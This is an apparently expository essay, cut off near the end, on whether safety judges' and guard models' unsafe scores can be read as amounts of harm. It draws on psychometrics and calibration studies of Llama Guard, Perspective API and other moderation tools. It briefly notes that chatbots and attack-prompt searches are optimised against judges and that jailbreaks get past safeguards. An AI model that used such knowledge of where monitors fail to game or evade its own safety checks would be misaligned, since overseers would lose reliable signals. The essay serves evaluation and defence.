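# Can safety judges' scores be read as degrees of harm?

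## What is a safety judge's score, and what would make it valid?

A safety judge is an AI model that assesses whether a text is harmful. Some safety judges are small classifiers that companies built to moderate online comments. Others are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. Guard models are language models that developers train specifically to label the messages going into or coming out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Many safety judges return a number between 0 and 1 along with the label, and researchers and platforms often treat that number as an amount of harm, so that 0.9 means something very bad and 0.2 means something mild. Whether this is justified depends partly on how the models compute the number. It also depends on when a test score measures what its users take it to measure, a question psychologists were already debating in the 1950s.

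Safety judges have three main uses. Chatbot operators run them on live traffic and automatically block any message that scores above a cut-off. Researchers run them on benchmarks, collecting a model's responses to a fixed set of dangerous requests and reporting either the share that the judge labels unsafe or the mean score. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions. They add that the "truth" behind benchmark scores typically comes from an automated labeller or a language model acting as judge. Developers also optimise against judges. A training process can reward a chatbot for responses that score low, and a search program can repeatedly rewrite an attack prompt, keeping changes that raise the response's score.

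A filter needs one threshold in roughly the right place, while a benchmark mean depends on the whole range of the score. Optimisation is the most demanding of these uses because it exploits any difference in score that is easy to produce, including differences that have nothing to do with harm.

A judge can assess the user's message (the prompt) or the chatbot's reply (the response), and the two verdicts can differ. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The response falls under criminal planning even though the prompt is harmless. The team, at Meta, released a guard model, also called Llama Guard, that handles both tasks with a change of wording in its instructions. The team reports that the moderation tools then available did not separate the two tasks.

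Llama Guard's input also includes the policy, a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each. In training, the team sometimes took a text that violated a category, deleted that category from the list, and changed the text's label to "safe". A score therefore applies to a text under a particular policy, and the same text can deserve a high score under one policy and a low score under another.

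### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Llama Guard's output always begins with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token, so the verdict sits in the first position. Write u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe". The softmax over these two tokens gives the unsafe probability:

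p = e^u / (e^u + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the "unsafe" logit is 2 higher, its probability p is e²/(e² + 1), or 7.39/8.39, which is about 0.88. The natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), known as the log-odds, converts that probability back to the gap of 2. The same change in the gap changes the probability less as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Widening the gap from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but going from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.10, and from 4 to 6 less than 0.02.

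Inan and colleagues write only that the score "can be read off from the probability of the first token", which suggests a softmax over the whole vocabulary rather than this two-way formula. The two versions differ when other tokens get some of the probability. If "unsafe" gets 0.60, "safe" gets 0.08 and everything else gets 0.32, the full softmax gives a score of 0.60 and the two-token version gives 0.88. The leftover probability should be tiny for a guard model trained thoroughly in the output format, but it may not be for a general model that has only an instruction to follow. Untuned Llama 2, for instance, produced only malformed output when the team tested it on a set of real user prompts without giving it examples.

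The paper uses the score in two ways. One is to compute the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe texts that the judge flags, and the curve plots one against the other as the cut-off changes. Llama Guard reached 0.945 on the team's own test prompts and 0.953 on responses, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's moderation tool reached 0.764 and 0.769. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave it unchanged.

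The other use is a cut-off at 0.5, which did not mark the same point on Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool. On the same prompts, the two judges had almost equal precision (0.880 for Llama Guard and 0.874 for OpenAI's tool), but Llama Guard caught 86% of the unsafe prompts and OpenAI's tool caught 25%. Part of that gap arose because the labels followed Meta's policy categories rather than OpenAI's.

Neither use requires the score to measure how much harm there is, and Inan and colleagues never claim that it does. Their training data gives little basis for such a claim. Meta's in-house red team, whose staff probe systems for failures, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and noted the category of violation, but did not record how serious each violation was.

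### Five ways to read it

A safety judge might give one chatbot response an unsafe probability of 0.88 and another 0.44. People draw at least five kinds of conclusion from numbers like these.

| Reading | What someone might conclude | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Binary flag | The response at 0.88 is unsafe and the one at 0.44 is not | The cut-off separates safe from unsafe texts with tolerable error |
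| Probability of breaking a policy | A text at 0.88 has an 88% chance of breaking the rules | About 88 in 100 texts with that score do break them |
| Ranking of texts | The response at 0.88 is the more harmful of the two | Worse texts generally score higher |
| Comparison between groups | Hindi responses, mostly near 0.88, are more harmful than English ones, mostly near 0.44 | Equally harmful texts score alike in both languages |
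| Amount of harm | A fall from 0.88 to 0.66 removes as much harm as a fall from 0.44 to 0.22 | Equal steps in score are equal steps in harm along the whole scale |

The table runs from modest claims to ambitious ones, but evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for those next to it. A judge might rank texts well by harmfulness while its probabilities are far off. It might also estimate the probability of rule-breaking very well and not rank texts by harm at all, since how likely a text is to break a rule and how bad it is are different properties. The 0.945 above shows that Llama Guard mostly scores unsafe prompts higher than safe ones. It does not measure the order within the unsafe group, where an insult and a bomb recipe carry the same label.

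The terms "ordinal scale" and "interval scale" come from Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the values only rank things, so any relabelling that keeps the order works just as well. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences between values also represent equal differences in the amount measured, so the only permissible relabelling is to multiply by a positive constant and add a constant. Means are fully meaningful on an interval scale, but Stevens warns that on an ordinal scale they are in error to the extent that the steps between successive values are unequal.

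A safety judge's output can be expressed as a probability or as log-odds, and nobody has shown that equal steps on either scale are equal steps of harm. Suppose chatbot A gives two responses that both score 0.70, and chatbot B gives one that scores 0.999 and one that scores 0.20. B looks safer by mean probability (0.60 against A's 0.70), but A looks safer by mean log-odds (0.85 against B's 2.76). Both scales put the individual responses in the same order, so if the score is only ordinal, the scores alone can't show which chatbot did better.

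Stevens granted that psychologists' "illegal" use of averages often led to fruitful results, and he did not want to ban it. Statisticians have since attacked his whole scheme of scale types. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use it ignore the classical criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. The objection is fair against anyone who treats scale types as strict rules for choosing statistics. But it does not make the comparison of chatbots A and B valid, because that conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of units. It is sensible to check whether a result still holds after switching from one form to the other, and to distrust it if it does not.

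Some common claims, such as "half as harmful", require a true zero as well as equal intervals. Stevens called a scale with both a ratio scale. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23, which roughly halves the score but does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. Grading severity directly does not avoid the problem. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, one of the tools that Inan and colleagues tested, returned whole numbers from 0 to 6, with 6 the most severe, and a step from 1 to 2 is not obviously the same size as a step from 5 to 6. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

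### Validity belongs to the interpretation

There is no agreed set of right answers about harmfulness to check a safety judge against. Policy labels record which rules a text breaks, human ratings vary with the rater, and real injuries are rare and hard to trace to a text. Psychologists faced the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the standard account of what to do when no outside criterion is fully adequate. A construct is the property a test is meant to capture. Researchers work out what the construct implies about things they can observe, then check whether the scores behave accordingly. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

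Validity therefore belongs to a particular reading of a judge's scores, not to the judge itself. Cronbach and Meehl write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Four decades later, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* makes the same point, treating validity as a property of what scores mean, which depends on who is responding and in what context. For the same guard model and the same scores, the flag reading can be well supported while the amount reading has no support. Everyone involved also has to mean the same thing by the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it does not. The problem is worse for "harmful", which can refer to the offence a text gives, the help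 it provides to a criminal or the legal risk to the company that publishes it.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and it is separate from validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, ties random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. If you run the same text through the same guard model twice, the first-token probability will be the same, apart from numerical noise, but a judge that scored texts by their length would be just as consistent. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets a somewhat stricter standard, which is that similar inputs should yield similar outputs, so a paraphrase shouldn't change the score much. But Cronbach and Meehl observe that high stability can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory. If a score measures degrees of harm, it should rise when someone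 adds working instructions to a vague threat, so stability in that case counts against this interpretation.

The first evidence to look for is whether the judge covers everything its users mean by harm, and only that. Messick names the two ways a test can fail at this: it can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can vary with something irrelevant to it. Llama Guard's original policy had six categories, including violence and hate, weapons, and self-harm. Dangerous medical advice given in good faith fits none of them well, so a low score on such advice would be little evidence of how harmful it is. Scores would vary irrelevantly if swear words or an unusual dialect raised them among equally harmful texts.

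Researchers can also check whether the scores agree with independent measures of harmfulness and don't follow measures of unrelated things too closely. Independence matters because measures can agree when they share the same error. Jacobs and Wallach discuss tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Several of these tools use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so they would probably agree with one another, and the agreement would hide their shared error. Two guard models trained on the same labels could also agree because they share errors.

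Messick asks that a score combine its parts in the same way the construct does. For commercial tools that return a separate score for each category, Inan and colleagues took the highest one as the overall score. That is a reasonable rule for flagging a text, since one violation is enough. As a measure of the amount of harm, it gives odd results. A text that scores 0.7 in four categories gets the same overall score as a text that scores 0.7 in one, and 0.7 for an insult counts the same as 0.7 for a weapon. Whether different harms belong on one scale is an empirical question, which psychometricians have tools to investigate, such as Rasch models.

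Validating a safety judge doesn't require a perfect criterion at the start. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first trusted it because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Over time it proved more consistent than touch and revealed regularities such as steady melting points, and a physical theory explained why mercury expands. Touch, the original criterion, became less important. In the same way, a safety judge could in principle become more trustworthy than the human ratings it was first checked against. But no comparable regularities or theory yet support a guard model's score, so when a judge disagrees with careful human raters, there is not yet reason to presume the judge is right.

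Cronbach and Meehl also describe a way to check school tests using coaching. The test is measuring something real if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, but it is a poor measure of ability if only the scores rise. The same check suits judges used as training targets, because training a chatbot to score well with a judge is a form of coaching.

### Why comparisons between groups need invariance

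Comparing groups of texts calls for one more kind of evidence. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the condition formally, crediting the definition to Mellenbergh. In slightly simplified notation, a score X is measurement invariant if

F(X | construct, group) = F(X | construct)

Here F is the distribution of the score, meaning the probability that the score is at or below each value, and the bar means "given". Among people with the same true level of the construct, scores must have the same distribution in every group. For a safety judge, texts take the place of test-takers, so equally harmful texts should have the same distribution of scores whether they are in English or Hindi, blunt or polite.

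When invariance holds, the groups may still differ in how harmful they really are, and a difference in scores can reveal that. Suppose instead that equally harmful texts tend to score 0.8 in English and 0.6 in Hindi. A chatbot that is equally harmful in both languages will then look safer in Hindi, and more data won't correct this. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, describe the same problem in international mathematics tests, where a gap between countries may come from the translation, the curriculum or pupils' familiarity with the question format. They also include groups that differ by an intervention, and the same respondents at different times, among the comparisons that need checking. A chatbot's outputs before and after a safety fix are two groups of this kind.

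Jacobs and Wallach describe a case in which a violation caused real harm. American health-care programmes used software to identify the patients with the greatest needs, with future cost as the measure of need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. The software may have predicted cost very well, but its scores still depended on race when need was held fixed. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

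Meredith points out that even when averages are equal, people with the same qualifications face different chances of selection if scores vary more in one group than in another. The same applies to filters. Suppose the log-odds for harmless texts in two languages both average −2 (a probability of about 0.12) and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in one language and 2 in the other. A cut-off at 0.5 would wrongly block about 2% of the texts in the first language and 16% in the second. Meredith also notes that invariance between the sexes does not guarantee invariance between age groups within each sex. Similarly, a judge that treats English and Spanish alike may still be inconsistent across dialects of either language.

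Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply Meredith's definition to machine learning and treat it as a necessary condition for any comparison between populations. If the condition fails, they argue, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. The condition is hard to check for a safety judge because a guard model gives only one number per text. Psychologists usually have many answers from each person, so they can fit the same statistical model in each group and compare how each question relates to the underlying trait. To hold harmfulness fixed, a researcher studying a safety judge has to establish it another way, such as with careful translations or human ratings, or by treating several judges as questions on a test and looking for differential item functioning (questions that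 work differently for different groups). Each method requires its own assumptions. For example, a faithful translation may be more or less harmful in another culture, and human raters may apply different standards to different languages.

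## Is a probability of "unsafe" the same as severity?

Companies that offer safety judges usually publish a definition of the score, and the definitions differ. In *Safety settings*, a guide for Gemini developers, Google explains that its filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. They block content based on that rating, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might consider the second more severe. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

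Google Cloud's content filters return both a probability score and a severity score. *Safety and content filters* defines the probability score as the likelihood that a response belongs to a category of harm, and the severity score as the magnitude of the harm it might do. Google Cloud warns that either can be high while the other is low. In its sample output for one blocked response, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. The same response has a lower probability for hate speech (0.11) than for sexual content (0.23), but a higher severity (0.28 compared with 0.09).

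These figures are only examples from a manual, but they show that the choice of score affects what a filter blocks. At the strictest threshold, the hate-speech rating would pass a filter that uses probability alone, because Google Cloud classes its probability score of 0.11 as negligible. A filter that also uses severity would block it, because Google Cloud classes its severity score of 0.28 as low. The filter in Google Cloud's web console uses probability only, while the default method for developers who call the model from their own software uses both scores. Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, an older reference page from October 2025, gives probability alone as the default, so developers who want severity to count are safer setting the method explicitly.

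OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that more accurately represent the probability that content violates the company's policies. OpenAI's current guide defines the scores more loosely, as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a category. In one of the guide's examples, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. That score is sensible because OpenAI defines the category by whether content depicts violence, but few people would call the picture very harmful. OpenAI handles severity partly by listing threatening harassment separately from harassment and graphic violence separately from violence, but the score within each category still measures the model's confidence.

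Microsoft instead grades text as safe, low, medium or high severity in each category of harm. According to its list of harm categories, the level is meant to indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. "I hate you! You are so stupid." is an example of low severity, and a plan to blow up a hospital is an example of high severity. Of these companies, Microsoft comes closest to measuring an amount of harm, but a single level can include very different content. Medium violence includes both historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it and instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm.

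AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns a "severity score" from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. AWS's *Score definitions* describes it as a measure of how strongly a text matches the criteria for a category, and AWS states that it is not the model's certainty. But AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry*, a technical reference page, describes higher values as greater severity. A text can match a category strongly without being severely harmful. For example, "You are an idiot" matches the idea of an insult about as closely as a text can, but other insults are far worse.

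The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free tool for scoring online comments that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Under this definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Perspective API's archived home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day of service, but its scores will stay in the research literature for much longer. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

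People easily mistake the probability that a text is toxic for a measure of how toxic it is. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024), for example, calls Perspective's output a probability score, then states in the next sentence that the higher the score, the more toxic the text. On GitHub, a user of a different set of toxicity models asked whether the models' scores were probabilities or represented "the extent of the toxicity", and was told they were probabilities.

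### Three quantities that fit between 0 and 1

The providers' definitions involve at least three quantities (AWS's strength of match is arguably a fourth). The first is the chance that a text breaks a policy. It expresses uncertainty, so more information about the text or its author should push it towards 0 or 1. The second is the share of raters who would object. More information need not change this share, because if half of all raters find a joke offensive, 0.5 is the right final answer. The third is severity, or how bad the harm is, which can be high or low whatever the other two are.

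Suppose a chatbot's policy bans insults and any help with violent crime. One user writes "You are an idiot". Another asks how long a certain sedative stays detectable in the blood. That user may be a patient with a drug test coming up, or may be planning to drug someone. The values below are invented, except the score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot". That score comes from Perspective's documentation, as the GitHub user quotes it, which explains that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

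| Quantity | "You are an idiot" | Question about the sedative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it breaks the policy | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Share of raters who would object | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Severity if it does break the policy | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, a filter that uses either the chance or the share of raters blocks the insult and lets the question through. A filter that uses severity does the reverse. Ideally an operator would consider both chance and severity. Multiplying them gives an expected harm of about 0.05 for the insult and 0.18 for the question, so the question deserves more attention even though it is probably innocent. But multiplying only makes sense if severity is on a ratio scale, and nobody has shown that any provider's severity score is. Google Cloud's default method avoids this problem by blocking when either score crosses the threshold.

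When a score is the share of raters who object, texts that differ in severity can also get the same score. A crude joke might get 0.6 because people's tastes differ, while a death threat in coded language might get 0.6 because four raters in ten don't know the code.

### The case for reading probability as degree

There is a serious argument that the probability of an "unsafe" label does track the amount of harm. Suppose every text has some true harmfulness h. A labeller's impression of it is h plus some random noise, and the labeller marks the text unsafe when that impression exceeds a threshold b. If the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then

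P(unsafe) = P(h + noise > b) = P(noise > b − h) = Φ((h − b)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The noise can stand for differences of opinion between raters, in which case P(unsafe) is the share of raters who object. It can also stand for one labeller's uncertainty, and then P(unsafe) is the chance that the labeller will mark the text unsafe.

If b and σ are the same for every text, the probability always rises with h, so it ranks texts correctly by harm. But it does not rise in equal steps. With b = 0 and σ = 1, texts with harmfulness 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.50, 0.84, 0.98 and 0.999, so the raw probability is not an amount of harm. Applying the inverse of Φ to the probability gives (h − b)/σ, which does rise by the same amount for each equal step in harm. If the noise follows a logistic curve, which is similar to a bell curve with slightly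 thicker tails, the log-odds also rise in equal steps. Transformed in this way, the scores of a judge that had learned these labelling probabilities accurately would measure harm on an interval scale, even though its training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe".

The argument also fits common sense. A text that nearly everyone calls unsafe will often be worse than one that splits opinion.

It fails when the noise differs between texts. Take a crude insult with h = 1 whose meaning is plain, so that σ is only 0.5, and a veiled threat with h = 2 that labellers find hard to interpret, so that σ is 2. With b = 0 for both:

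- The insult scores Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2) = 0.98.
- The threat scores Φ(2/2) = Φ(1) = 0.84.

The threat is more harmful but gets the lower score. Switching to log-odds doesn't fix this, because it keeps the texts in the same order. When b = 0, the score depends only on the ratio h/σ, so a text that is twice as harmful scores lower whenever its noise is more than twice as large.

Below the threshold, noise raises the score instead. A clear text with h = −1 and σ = 0.5 scores 0.02, while a less harmful but more ambiguous one with h = −2 and σ = 2 scores 0.16. Ambiguity pulls scores towards 0.5 from both directions, so a score of 0.84 could come from a moderately harmful text that is fairly clear or a very harmful one that is ambiguous.

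The threshold can also vary. A company might forbid every slur but allow fairly graphic violence in fiction, which means a low b for slurs and a high b for violence. With σ = 1, a slur with h = 0.5 and b = −1 scores 0.93, and a violent story with h = 1.5 and b = 1 scores 0.69. The slur scores higher because it is further past its threshold, even though the story is more harmful on this scale.

How much this matters depends on how much noise and thresholds vary among real texts. They probably do vary, because whether language is harmful depends heavily on context. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. A real judge also makes errors beyond any noise in the labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey of how people rate online comments,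 Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic.

A single probability cannot separate harmfulness (h) from noise (σ), because one number cannot determine two unknowns. Graded ratings from several people could separate them at least roughly, with the average rating estimating h and the spread estimating σ.

### What yes-or-no labels teach

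Most guard models learn from "safe" or "unsafe" labels rather than graded ratings. A typical training method penalises the judge by −ln(p) when a text is labelled "unsafe" and the judge gives that label a probability of p. If the judge gives 0.99 to both an insult and a bomb recipe labelled "unsafe", the penalty is about 0.01 for each. Raising either score to 0.999 would reduce its penalty by about 0.009, so the penalty doesn't reward the judge for scoring the recipe above the insult. The judge learns from the labels where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, but they contain no direct information about how far beyond it a text is.

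The labels do carry some indirect information about severity, which the threshold-and-noise argument relies on. Texts near the boundary get mixed labels and texts far from it get consistent ones, so a judge could in principle learn distance from the rate of disagreement. But disagreement quickly becomes rare as h grows. With b = 0 and σ = 1, labellers would mark a text with h = 1 as safe 16% of the time, a text with h = 3 about 1 time in 740, and a text with h = 5 about 1 time in 3.5 million. Llama Guard's dataset of roughly 14,000 examples is far too small to show the difference between h = 3 and h = 5. So the labels are least informative about the worst texts, where differences in severity matter most.

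A judge's scores may still rise with severity, for example because extreme texts contain more of the features that the judge has learned to associate with "unsafe". Only a comparison with human severity ratings can show whether this happens.

Sometimes the raters did grade severity, but the dataset's creators discarded the grades. Raters for Civil Comments, a widely used source of toxicity labels containing about 2 million public comments, could choose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) explains that the dataset counts both "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and the other answers as 0. The final value is the fraction of raters who gave a positive answer, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

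A comment's toxicity value is the fraction of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic". If all ten raters choose "toxic", the comment gets 1.0, and it gets the same value if all ten choose "very toxic". If six choose "very toxic" and four choose "not toxic", it gets 0.6. The separate value for "severe toxicity" is also a fraction of raters, so it measures how many people called the comment severely toxic rather than how severe it was. Yet a programming textbook's section on the data, Packt's *What is in the data?*, describes the main value as the "degree of toxicity", with 1 as the maximum.

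To study severity, Jigsaw ran a public contest, with entries due by January 2022, in which competitors scored about 14,000 Wikipedia discussion comments. San José State University's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* explains that the organisers compared the scores with human rankings of pairs of comments. Asking people which of two comments is worse gives direct information about how toxic comments rank against each other, which yes-or-no labels cannot provide.

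### Recalibrating abuse scores

Researchers questioned how to interpret these scores well before guard models existed. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) asked whether differences in an abuse classifier's scores reflect real differences in the likelihood of abuse. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election and scored them with Perspective. They then drew 50 tweets from each 0.05 band of scores, for a total of 1,000. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet as toxic or not, using Perspective's own definition and without seeing the scores.

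Perspective ranked the tweets well, scoring a toxic tweet above a non-toxic one about 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.899), where "toxic" means that most of the five annotators called it toxic. But the scores were far too high as probabilities. Only about 20% of tweets that scored around 0.7 were toxic by that definition. Each annotator also called tweets toxic much less often than the scores implied, which is evidence against reading 0.7 as 7 in 10 readers objecting. The annotators were all university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30, and they disagreed a good deal, with the number of tweets they called toxic ranging from 12 to 103. Other readers might have been harsher, but they would have had to be much harsher to match the scores.

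Part of the explanation may be how Jigsaw set the scale. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 is the correct probability for such a dataset, which means odds of 7 to 3. If only one text in ten is toxic, the odds drop to 7 to 27, a probability of 0.21, assuming the toxic and non-toxic texts are otherwise of the same kinds. This is another difference between probability and severity, because the right probability for a given score depends on the collection a tweet comes from, while the tweet's severity does not.

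Inflated scores can distort research findings. Adding up each tweet's probability of being toxic gives an estimate of the amount of abuse, so 50 tweets with a 0.2 chance each should include about 10 toxic ones. Doing this with Perspective's raw scores would greatly overestimate the abuse. Using a cut-off instead makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice. For one candidate, Ivan Lewis, a cut-off of 0.8 gives 2 toxic tweets and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 10.

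Vidgen and colleagues fitted a curve that converts each raw score into the observed probability of toxicity, then tested it on the fifth of the tweets they had held back. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not). It fell from 0.25 to 0.06, a large improvement for anyone who wants to count toxic tweets.

Recalibration does not turn the scores into amounts of harm. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a raw score twice as high does not mean that abuse is twice as likely, or that its "strength" is twice as great. Recalibration corrects the likelihoods, so that 0.8 means twice the chance of 0.4, but it can't make the scores measure strength, because the new curve is also fitted to yes-or-no labels. This kind of recalibration also keeps the texts in the same order, so a veiled threat that scored below a crude insult beforehand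 will not score above it afterwards.

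## Are the probabilities calibrated?

Vidgen and colleagues found that Perspective's scores were far too high to serve as probabilities of toxicity. Guard models' scores need the same check. If a guard model gives 100 texts an unsafe probability of 0.9, about 90 of them should break the policy. A judge is calibrated if the observed frequency matches the stated probability in this way at every level of the score. Its scores can be read as probabilities only if it is calibrated. It is less obvious whether calibration also helps someone who wants to read the score as an amount of harm.

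The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher takes the judge's confidence in whichever label it chose, which is p if the label is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". The next step is to sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, N is the total number, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a judge makes 100 predictions with 0.95 confidence and gets 75 right, a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. It makes another 100 with 0.60 confidence and gets 60 right, so there is no gap. The ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10, or 10%. The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so 0.75 confidence with 95% accuracy in the first group would give the same result.

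Expected calibration error (ECE) can also miss errors in the unsafe probability when it is computed from confidence in the chosen label. Suppose a judge gives 100 texts an unsafe probability of 0.8, and 60 of them are unsafe. It gives another 100 texts 0.2, and none of them are unsafe. The judge assigns its chosen label a probability of 0.8 for all 200 texts, and 160 of those labels are correct, so its ECE is zero. But both unsafe probabilities are 0.2 too high, and a benchmark that reports the mean score would give 0.50 when 30% of the texts are unsafe.

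### Nine guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They used the two-token formula to get probabilities from nine guard models on twelve public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

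Most of the guards were overconfident. On one set of test prompts, most confidences from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were above 90%. The Llama Guard models' errors on these prompts were mostly failures to flag harmful ones. The original Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, so a score near 0 was much weaker evidence of safety than it looked.

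On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same outputs, most of that error came from underconfidence, meaning that verdicts were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% is only possible if at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 of the 34.9 points.

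Liu and colleagues also grouped responses to jailbreaks by the chatbot that wrote them. One judge, HarmBench-Mistral, had an ECE of 3.0% on the 62 responses from Qwen and 30.1% on the 45 from Solar. ECE tends to come out too high in small samples like these, so part of the difference may be chance. If any of it is real, the same score means different things for different chatbots, which is a problem for people who rank chatbots by their mean score.

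In another test, the team replaced the chatbot's response with a single space, which can hardly be harmful. Llama Guard 3 still gave it an average unsafe probability of 0.84 when the prompt was unsafe, compared with 0.37 when the prompt was safe, so its response score depended partly on the prompt. A single word could also change the score a lot. The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt an unsafe probability of 0.25 and the word "unsafe" alone 0.82.

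### Evidence from 2026

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and guard models on the same texts, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The six general-purpose models were fairly old open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All six were overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 12.6% to 36.8%.

Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless texts. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful texts, and its ECE was 31% on harmful texts and 6% on harmless ones. Its overall ECE was only 12.7%, below the average of those two figures, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

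These separate figures for harmful and harmless texts help locate errors, but they don't really measure calibration. If a calibrated judge gives 100 texts a score of 0.8, 80 of them are harmful and 20 are not. The judge is right about all 80 harmful texts and wrong about all 20 harmless ones, with 80% confidence each time. Both groups therefore show a gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the judge is calibrated.

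The four guard models were better calibrated on average, with ECEs from 7.6% to 17.8%, compared with an average of 20.5% for the general-purpose models. But two of them had trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, and the guards' average was 13% with those cases excluded. Good calibration didn't guarantee good detection. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, had a lower ECE than the average general-purpose model but missed half of the harmful texts.

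A different design produced somewhat better calibration. Most guard models read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, introduced, starts from the label instead. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them if the text has the label "unsafe", then does the same with the label "safe". Its score is the difference between the two results:

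log-odds = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

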